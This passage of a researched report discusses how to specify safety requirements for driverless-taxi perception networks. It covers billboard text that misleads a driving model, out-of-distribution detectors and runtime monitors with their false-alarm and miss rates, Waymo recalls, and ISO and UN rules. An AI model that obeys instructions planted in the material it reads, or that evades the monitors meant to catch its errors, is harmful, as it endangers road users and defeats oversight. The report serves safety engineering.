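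For a car, the outside material includes any text along the road. In one scene from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model is ordered to drive ahead while a billboard reads "TURN RIGHT", which the model should ignore. In another, a model ordered to drive forward ignored a "Road Closed" sign and kept going. Removing all text from the camera images would stop the model from following billboards, but it would also make the model more likely to miss road signs.

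The definition based on ε is little help with text, because text has no brightness values to measure and adding the word "not" to a command can reverse its meaning. Engineers can instead require the taxi's path to stay the same when a command's spelling changes but its meaning does not, and test this with pairs of commands. For text in the scene, they could put the same words on an official road sign and on an advertisement. The taxi would have to obey the sign and ignore the advertisement, and a test criterion would need a separate threshold for each.

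## Requirements for inputs unlike the training data

Ordinary traffic also produces inputs that a network handles badly, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The taxi's engineers cannot list all of these inputs in advance, so they need requirements for how the car detects unfamiliar inputs and what it does next.

### Four cases

An input can be unfamiliar in at least four ways, and each calls for a different requirement:

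| Case | Example | What engineers could require |
|---|---|---|
| A known object in new conditions | A pedestrian seen through frost on the lens | Detect her as reliably as in clear images, up to a stated amount of frost |
| A new kind of object | A reclining wheelchair | Keep clear of it, even without the right label |
| A familiar scene with an unfamiliar meaning | A police officer holds traffic at a green light | Obey the officer before the light |
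| Conditions outside the ODD | Deep water on a city street | Notice it and stop before reaching it |

Unusual situations are hard to detect when everything in them looks familiar. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. They argue that existing detectors rely on unusual textures, and a cone's texture is the same in both places.

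Being outside the ODD is different from being unlike the training data. Engineers write the ODD as a list of conditions, while the training data contain whatever the developers happened to collect. The woman in the reclining wheelchair, for example, is inside the taxi's ODD but unlike anyone in its training images.

Training data can also include inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the ODD with the 12,212 training images of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the training images were inside the ODD. Similarly, a taxi's network could have been trained on snowy images even though the taxi isn't allowed to drive in snow.

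A carmaker needs two checks. One compares the weather, map position and speed with the car's operational design domain (ODD), but would not flag a wheelchair user, even if the training data contained none. The other compares the camera image with the training data, but might accept a snowstorm outside the ODD if the training data included similar images. Several of the engineers Habibullah and colleagues interviewed mentioned the need to detect when a car leaves its ODD. Requirements for this must state what to detect and how accurately.

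### Why the list has no end

Engineers can sort their training images by the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) and collect more for any condition with few images, such as snow at night. This works only for conditions that somebody has named, and no list of unseen cases can be complete. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said that cars "will end up in situations that no one could predict".

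Engineers can still estimate how often the taxi will meet something that is not on the list. A statistical rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once:

share of future encounters with a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all encounters so far)

If a fleet has recorded 200,000 encounters with objects on the road, and 40 kinds of object appeared only once, about one future encounter in 5,000 will involve a kind that the fleet has never recorded. For 1,000 taxis with 100 encounters each a day, that is about 20 such encounters a day. The estimate assumes that the taxis keep driving in similar places, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide objects into kinds. It does not predict what the new objects will be, so the car has to recognise them as unfamiliar when they appear.

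### A score and a threshold

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability in the network's output. If the highest probability is 70 per cent, for "pedestrian", the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This method is weak because networks often assign very high probabilities to wrong answers.

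PixOOD, a recent method, compares each part of the image with the training data instead. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works:

1. A large pretrained network divides the image into patches, for example 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 known classes, PixOOD calculates how strongly a classifier assigns the patch to that class and how far the patch's numbers lie from the nearest of 1,000 typical examples.
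3. From these two values, it works out F, the share of training patches of that class that fit the class no better than this patch does.

The score is 1 minus the largest F of any class:

s = 1 − max F

For a patch of an ordinary coat, F might be 0.6 for "person", which gives a score of 0.4. For a patch of the reclining wheelchair, the best match might be "bicycle" with an F of 0.04 (these values are invented). The score is then 0.96, which exceeds a threshold of 0.95 and triggers an alarm.

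That threshold also limits false alarms. A familiar patch can score above 0.95 only if it is among the worst-fitting 5 per cent of its own class, so PixOOD flags at most 5 per cent of familiar patches. This limit holds for patches like those in the training data, but a new city may contain many more that fit badly.

Researchers summarise a detector's performance with a figure called FPR95, but they define it in two ways. In papers on road scenes, they usually set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar pixels and report the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags by mistake. In papers on image classification, they often set it to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts by mistake. An FPR95 of 10 per cent means 10 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses under the first definition, but 5 per cent false alarms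 and 10 per cent misses under the second. A requirement should state the false-alarm rate and the miss rate and avoid the abbreviation.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

The taxi processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a requirement to accept 95 per cent of familiar images would still allow 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Nearly all alarms would be false. If the taxi meets one unfamiliar object an hour, has it in view for three seconds, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those 30 images, about 28 of the more than 1,800 alarms that hour would be correct, or fewer than 2 per cent. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours, the detector could flag only one familiar image in 360,000.

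Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after the detector flags several images in a row. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, and would occur roughly once in 89 hours of driving. The detector would still catch most unfamiliar objects, since it needs only one run of five flagged images among 30.

In practice, successive images are similar, so steam from a manhole may look unfamiliar in all 30 images that show it. If the 1,800 false alarms came in 60 such episodes, the filter would still leave 60 an hour. Misses can also persist across successive images.

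Waiting also means the taxi travels further before it responds. The fifth alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and at 50 km/h the taxi covers 5.6 metres in that time. Uber's one-second delay before braking, which contributed to the crash in Arizona, was also meant to suppress false alarms.

### Results on road scenes

The main public tests use photographs in which people have marked every pixel of the unexpected objects, such as animals or lost cargo. Mu and colleagues compare their own detector, LARAD, with earlier ones. The figures are the percentages of ordinary pixels that each detector flags when it catches 95 per cent of the unexpected ones, and a dash means that they list no result:

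| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD (2026) | 2.51 | 0.07 | 3.96 | 11.58 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 54.33 | 0.30 | 4.30 | 0.54 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 7.70 | 0.05 | 4.78 | – |
| UEM (2025) | 4.70 | 0.10 | 8.95 | – |
| UNO (2024) | 1.98 | 0.20 | 7.40 | 2.70 |

The best rates are low, but no detector is best on every collection. PixOOD's rate is a hundred times higher on one collection than on another. LARAD does worst on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the very small, isolated obstacles there. A carmaker that chose a detector by its result on one collection could badly misjudge how well it would work on the roads where its cars drive.

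The rankings are also uncertain. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) gives OoDDINO a rate of 2.11 per cent on RoadAnomaly, less than half Mu and colleagues' figure and better than LARAD's. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so a few difficult images can change the rankings.

Mu and colleagues trained LARAD to detect misplaced objects by cutting familiar items out of street images and pasting them onto the road, which produced more than 6,000 training images. On RoadAnomaly, these images raised LARAD's average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent. This measure covers all kinds of object together, so it does not show how many misplaced cones LARAD now finds. LARAD still raised false alarms at a carriage and at distant mountains, which were absent from its training scenes.

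Most of these tests count only pixels on or near the road. De Martino and colleagues tested their version of PixOOD on 1,203 images of small obstacles, and it flagged 1.81 per cent of ordinary pixels in the road area but 70.49 per cent in the whole image. Some of the flagged buildings and trees may have looked unlike the training data, but a car shouldn't brake for them. Engineers can set the monitor to ignore everything off the road, but it then relies on another network to find the road, and that network may also make mistakes around an unfamiliar object.

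Even when a detector wrongly flags only 1.81 per cent of ordinary road pixels, it is hard to work out how many false alarms that would cause. If the road fills a quarter of a 2.1-million-pixel image, the detector would flag about 9,500 ordinary pixels. These are easy to filter out if they are scattered singly, but if clustered they could form a square almost 100 pixels wide, which would look like a large obstacle. The requirement should therefore be expressed as false alarms per hour of driving.

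A supplier should have to show speed and accuracy in the same test. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD's speed from about 4 to 75 images a second on a small computer suitable for vehicles, but they reached 75 with images reduced to 640 pixels in width and measured the 1.81 per cent at 2,048 pixels. In their tests on railway images, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels raised the false-alarm rate from 30 to 37 per cent for one version and from 30 to 56 per cent for another.

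### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

A detector could recognise every unfamiliar input and still be a poor safety monitor, because a network often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and makes some mistakes on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject the network's errors, for which unfamiliarity is only a proxy.

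They tested this by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They ran two types of network, trained on small pictures, on familiar test images mixed with new kinds of object, altered images or attacks, in 54 combinations. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the remaining errors. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. For example, one network classified 93.7 per cent of the original images correctly, and 80.4 per cent after a moderate change in brightness. Rejecting all the altered images would discard about four correct answers for every error caught.

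On the road, the perfect novelty detector could miss a far higher share of errors, because new objects are rare. Suppose the same network, with its error rate of 6.3 per cent, sees 999 familiar images and one new object. It makes about 64 errors, and the detector catches only the one on the new object. That error may be the most dangerous, but a safety case would also have to cover the 63 on familiar images.

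Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the goal. The monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts Guérin and colleagues' definition of a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

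Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, later tested three monitors together on the runway network. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. A novelty monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, against the training data. An error monitor checked whether the network's internal values resembled those behind its correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the errors that a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages of all images:

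| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, so Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Only the error monitor was clearly better than chance, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument.

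A second experiment favours the novelty monitor. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image. The error monitor rejected only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points that were wrong and 8.5 of the 18.4 that were correct, which is worse than chance. This may be because it examines the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network draws none. A monitor of this type would also miss the wheelchair user if the taxi's network drew no box around her.

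In medium fog, however, the novelty monitor rejected 59 per cent of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because fog is rare, but conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

Defenders of novelty detection can add that engineers can count errors only on labelled images, which don't include the new objects a taxi will meet on the road. A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. Recognising the wheelchair user from one side is no evidence that the network will recognise her from another. Guérin and colleagues' position is compatible with these points, because they want tests of error detection to include unfamiliar inputs. For a carmaker, the sensible criterion is the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches, measured separately for familiar and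 unfamiliar inputs.

### Recalls of driverless cars

Three Waymo recalls show what else can fail once a car has detected something unusual. Waymo described each in a report to NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

The first concerned school buses, for which American drivers must generally stop when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports about a Waymo car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars stopped or began to stop for such buses and then drove on too early. Its software has a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After the update, the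 software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

The cars had responded to the buses, so the input was not at fault. A faulty prediction triggered the problem, but the deeper fault was in the requirements. "Stay stopped for a school bus" can conflict with "do not hold up priority vehicles", and the software prioritised the wrong one. Waymo corrected the order of priority in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo (Topka, 2025). The recall report does not explain why Waymo's pre-release tests did not reveal the conflict.

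Two months later, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear daylight, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly requested help, but the human fallback failed. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause, and its account does not include what the assistant could see.

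In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to a case summary on the website The Machine Record. The update clearly did not end the problem, but the rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the period before the update was about two months and the period after it was nearly a year.

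The second recall, of 3,871 cars, concerned roadworks on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which leaves open whether the input or the requirement was at fault. The report also does not show whether the signs and cones looked unlike the training data.

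Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority, and making the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its driverless cars, one because they had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The freeway-lane recall suggests that the June update had not solved the problem.

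The third recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault was therefore in the car's response rather than its perception. It is unclear from the report whether engineers had specified slowing down or the software had failed to carry out an instruction to stop. Stopping for every possible flood would cause many needless stops at puddles, so slowing may have been a deliberate compromise. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

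Waymo left the cause field blank in all three reports. A better novelty detector would probably not have helped with the school buses or the flood, because the software had already detected them. It might have helped in Phoenix, if the signs were unusual.

### Specifying the monitor

A requirement for a runtime monitor has to specify how the system responds to an alarm, as well as when the monitor raises one. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people, eight from industry and two from universities, about why such requirements are hard to write. One difficulty is that requirements for the training data can be unclear. One interviewee had to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.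 Without an answer, engineers can't define when an input is too unlike the training data.

Heyn and colleagues suggest linking data requirements to runtime monitors. If a data requirement sets a minimum brightness for training images, a monitor can check the average brightness during driving and raise an alarm when it falls below the same value. This check takes little computation and can be traced to the requirement, but it protects only against the conditions that somebody chose to measure. If the training data included no wheelchair users, for example, a brightness monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm when one appeared, because a wheelchair user hardly changes the average brightness of the image.

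Interviewees also struggled to choose a quantity for the monitor to check. One said of confidence scores, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Another could see only the network's inputs and outputs, because the supplier would not reveal more. A carmaker that wants an error monitor that uses a network's internal values has to secure access to them in the contract. The same interviewee said that cars have little computing power to spare and that a second check lowers the share of real objects the system reports.

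For the taxi, a specification could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What it watches | The taxi's path up to 40 metres ahead, and the weather, water and map position against the ODD |
| Reaction time | Braking starts within 1.1 seconds after an obstacle enters the watched area |
| Misses | Braking starts in time in at least 95% of encounters in which the perception network misses an obstacle |
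| False alarms | At most one needless slowdown an hour and one needless stop in 100 hours |
| Fallback | Slow down at the first alarm, stop if it persists, and stay stopped until the way is clear |

The reaction time follows from the distance. If the taxi drives at speed v, brakes at a rate a and can first see an obstacle at distance d, the time left before it must brake is

t = d/v − v/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with braking of 4 metres per second squared and a distance of 40 metres, t is about 1.1 seconds. The monitor's calculation, any wait for repeated alarms and the build-up of brake pressure must all fit into that time. At 70 km/h, t is negative, so the taxi would hit the obstacle even if it reacted at once. The engineers would then have to extend the monitor's range, allow harder braking or limit the speed.

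The limit on misses applies to encounters rather than individual images. By the 3/p rule, the engineers need about 60 encounters without a failure to support the 95 per cent figure, and a separate 60 with wheelchair users. People outside the development team should choose the obstacles, keep them secret and replace them after each test, so that developers cannot tune the monitor to them. Because nobody can draw a random sample of unknown objects, the result strictly applies only to objects like those in the test.

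By the same rule, 300 hours of driving without a needless stop support the limit of one per 100 hours. The engineers have to apply the limits on misses and false alarms together, because a monitor can raise few false alarms and still catch no hazardous misses, as the fuzzy-rule monitor did.

Slowing down as a first response makes false alarms less disruptive, because passengers will tolerate an occasional slowdown more readily than a full stop. Halving the speed from 50 to 25 km/h also cuts the braking distance from 24 metres to 6. The taxi must become more careful when an input looks unfamiliar. SMIRK's guard instead discarded detections that looked unfamiliar, so the car did not brake for an unfamiliar pedestrian. On a freeway, however, a stopped car is itself a hazard, and pulling over requires the perception that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

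If the fallback includes a remote assistant, the requirements should also set a test criterion for the assistant. The company could show assistants recorded scenes of school buses with the same time pressure and image quality as in service. To support a claim that their error rate is below 1 per cent, they would have to answer about 300 scenes without a mistake. The engineers should also specify what the car does when an assistant's answer contradicts the car's sensors. If there may be a school bus, the car could stay stopped until a second assistant has checked the scene.

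## What standards, regulators and companies ask for

The taxi's engineers have to choose the thresholds for their monitor themselves. Before the taxi carries passengers, the company has to convince outsiders, such as an assessor or an approval authority, that those thresholds are strict enough. Standards and regulations describe the kinds of argument and evidence the company should present, but they rarely give a number that a neural network must reach.

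### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published its main standard for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems but contains few specifics. According to the introduction to the final draft, ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and develops so quickly. Each project instead writes its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the AI system.

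Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle's engineers, who pass the resulting safety requirements to the AI team. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what the team must then do. The main steps are these:

1. Define the inputs that the system must handle, from the roads and weather in the ODD to the resolution of the images.
2. Refine the safety requirements, and trace each refined one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure.
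3. Justify that the refined requirements are enough to achieve the vehicle-level ones, or to prevent or reduce the effects of the network's weaknesses.
4. Report to the vehicle's engineers any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets for only some inputs.

The fourth step lets a company use an imperfect network if the rest of the car compensates for its weaknesses. If the taxi's network often misses people in reclining wheelchairs at night, the AI team must report this, and the vehicle's engineers could add a lidar check or exclude night driving from the ODD. However, the team can only report weaknesses it has found.

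ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to analyse its datasets for gaps that could violate a safety requirement, and to link every requirement on the data to a safety requirement on the AI system. The standard names nine safety-related properties of data. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects papers on vehicle regulation, lists them as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A reviewer could cite representativeness when asking why a dataset lacks images of wheelchair users, but the team still has to decide how many such images are enough.

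The standard also requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component. It has a section on designing metrics and thresholds and an annex of common metrics, but the developer chooses the threshold values. The team must derive its test cases with established methods from ISO 26262, such as testing values just on either side of a boundary. Boundary testing works well for brake pressure, but nobody knows where the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" runs among all possible images, so engineers can apply the method only to conditions they can measure, such as distance or brightness. Another clause requires evidence that the system has no unintended functions, which for a neural network is almost as open-ended as "detect all pedestrians".

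Much of the advice on the three weaknesses is in an annex of possible design measures, which covers out-of-distribution data, robust training, heat maps and the calibration of confidence scores. ISO labels this annex "informative", meaning that it gives guidance but sets no obligations, so a company can conform to the standard without producing heat maps.

ISO has already marked the document for revision. ISO seems to have planned to split it into parts, because it registered a project for a Part 2 called "General requirements". It recorded that project as abandoned on 16 March 2026, so the form of the next edition is uncertain.

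### A stop sign, from requirement to evidence

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the guide for the British Standards Institution (which shares its initials with Germany's BSI but has nothing to do with it). The guide applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera system that detects traffic signs. These are the main steps for stop signs:

| Level | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Car | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
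| Detector | Find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, avoid false signs, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Network | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| Data | Include equally many images of every type of sign, and examples of every viable combination of conditions |
| Evidence | Mean average precision reaches 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

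The requirements are traceable, as a brake engineer would expect, but some of the steps between them are weakly justified. Hawkins doesn't specify how many misses are permitted, so nobody can check whether the 95 per cent figure follows from that number. The answer also depends on how many signs the car passes, how many detections it needs before it stops, and whether the misses fall on the same signs.

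The requirement on false stop signs is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the network must report no sign in at least 99 per cent of such images, but read literally, the sentence permits false signs in up to 99 per cent of them. Even the stricter reading allows one false sign every ten seconds on average at ten images a second, so the rest of the car has to filter them out.

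The next step replaces the three detector requirements with one number. A detector gives each box a confidence score. When engineers accept lower scores, the detector finds more signs but also reports more false ones. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over recall levels from 0 to 100 per cent. Mean average precision averages this figure over several types of object, or over several standards for how closely a box must fit.

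A network can reach the required average precision of 0.90 and still fail the higher-level requirement to find the sign in 95 per cent of images. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of stop signs, with perfectly placed boxes and no false detections, and never finds the other 10 per cent. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 90 per cent and counts as 0 beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. Hawkins acknowledges that engineers have to justify the threshold against all three detector requirements, but the worked example does not include that justification.

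The listed conditions are rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would require 74,304. Some combinations (glare in thick fog, perhaps) may not be viable. The developers generate some of the missing images artificially, using generative AI for rain and glare.

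The car is meant for British roads, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team removes signs that Britain does not use and argues that the two cameras are comparable. Writing this argument down lets an assessor see it and reject it.

People who took no part in development assemble the final test images. A tool called DeepCert then increases the haze until the network falls below 0.90, which happens at a haze level somewhere above 0.5. Hawkins wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. But the example gives no results for human drivers and does not convert a haze level of 0.5 into metres of visibility. Engineers would need both to say how much fog the car may drive in. Hawkins suggests restricting the car to a certain level of fog as one possible outcome.

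The example contains no requirement on attacks or explanations. It does include a simple runtime monitor, in which the software that prepares the images may reject any that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state.

### Related standards

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It sorts AI by its task and by how far existing standards can be used to show that it is safe. Class I is AI for which those standards are sufficient, and ISO's example is AI in a car for which ISO 26262 alone is enough. A perception network would hardly belong in Class I, since nobody can write down what it should do for every image. ISO/PAS 8800 borrows many ideas from TR 5469 but does not use its classes.

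ISO/TS 5083 covers whole automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products and centres on the safety case. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning, but sets no pass/fail limits on performance. A company that followed all of these standards would have a thorough safety case but would still have to choose its own acceptable miss rate for pedestrians.

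### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The two texts have the same technical provisions. UN Regulation 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as European Union members. Global Technical Regulation 26 can also serve countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for Regulation 26 and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

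A manufacturer has to provide four main things:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks over the system's whole life, which auditors examine
- a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible
- monitoring and reports once the cars are in use, supported by a data recorder in each car

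The last of these matters because tests don't catch everything, as Waymo's recalls showed. According to the forum's minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

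The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what such a driver would do. One company might compare its taxi with average crash rates and another with a model of an alert driver's reaction time, so the same network could pass one comparison and fail the other.

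The guidance interprets the regulations without adding obligations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United Kingdom has found that Regulation 185 sets some requirements without saying how to assess them, and describes some assessments that match no requirement. When a requirement has no assessment, manufacturers have to guess what evidence the authority will accept. In October 2026 the UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

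Monitoring also needs measured quantities. The European Commission tested two on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. These measures are useful for spotting trends in a fleet, but most individual warnings could still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. A regulator would also have to choose the level that triggers an investigation.

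The regulations apply whatever technology a car uses, so they contain little that is specific to AI. Their statements about AI were still contentious enough that, on 19 December 2025, the associations of carmakers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a paper titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links the paper to the draft global regulation.

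Driving models are on the agenda for the next phase. In October 2026 Japan proposed identifying the problems with end-to-end systems, discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and amending the rules if necessary. Japan's concerns include decisions that nobody can inspect, behaviour that is hard to reproduce, and accidents whose root cause investigators cannot find. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments, so the taxi company could launch a driving model well before any requirement specific to end-to-end systems exists.

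### The UN working group on AI

A separate UN group has been studying AI in vehicles since 2025 to write a reference document. The EU insisted from the start that this work must not prejudge whether binding rules are needed later. The draft of May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists all three weaknesses among the risks: black-box behaviour, lack of robustness, and distribution shift, where data on the road differ from a network's training data. For each risk, it gives "illustrative" practices drawn from standards and research.

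Members disagreed in their comments on this draft, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. France supported keeping adversarial inputs and unreliable confidence estimates on the list of risks. OICA and CLEPA wanted to drop a paragraph on systematic differences in performance in favour of the one before it. One such difference would presumably be a network detecting wheelchair users less often than people on foot. The American carmakers' council wanted neutral statements of fact that would not anticipate any regulation.

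Germany and Japan came closest to numerical requirements. In May 2026 they proposed recommended requirements on how to classify the risk of an AI system, derive general and AI-specific requirements from it, set requirements for datasets, and define test criteria and thresholds. Evaluation would be repeated during development and continue throughout the vehicle's life. The proposal draws on a German guidance document listed under December 2025 in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic*. It describes how to set a threshold for a particular use, as do the process guidelines that the German BSI had already sent to the UN.

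In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different method, an "AI management system" with rules for how a company handles its data, models, tests and updates. Authorities would audit the company's organisation and would not require AI tests for particular products or a new approval for each updated model. This would save a great deal of work, but a well-run company can still train a network that fails to detect people in dark coats, and only a test of that network would reveal the problem.

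The group did not finish its document by June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, with a formal version due in June 2027. In the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* page, Sweden's representative points out that approval authorities and their testing organisations still need to know how to assess the use of AI, a question that will remain even after the formal version is due.

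### European and national rules

Little of the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly to the taxi's perception network. The Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" AI, including safety components of products that need outside approval. But Article 2(2) exempts several kinds of product with their own approval laws, including motor vehicles, from most of the Act. In the Act as adopted, the only provisions that apply to high-risk AI in these products are Article 6(1), which defines what counts as high-risk; Articles 102 to 109; Article 112, which concerns reviews of the Act; and, in some cases, a provision on supervised trials.

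Articles 107 and 109 of the EU AI Act require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those requirements therefore affect carmakers only once the Commission has changed the vehicle rules. This exception covers only high-risk systems, so a dashboard chatbot may still fall under other parts of the Act.

The EU's rules for approving automated vehicles are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission amended in 2026 to cover more kinds of vehicle and bring its definitions closer to the UN's. As adopted in 2022, the regulation contains a rare numerical limit for the whole car, an indicative one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. By the 3/p rule, showing on the road that a vehicle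 meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years for 1,000 taxis driving day and night. A large fleet could accumulate those hours, but only after launch, and the limit does not specify how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

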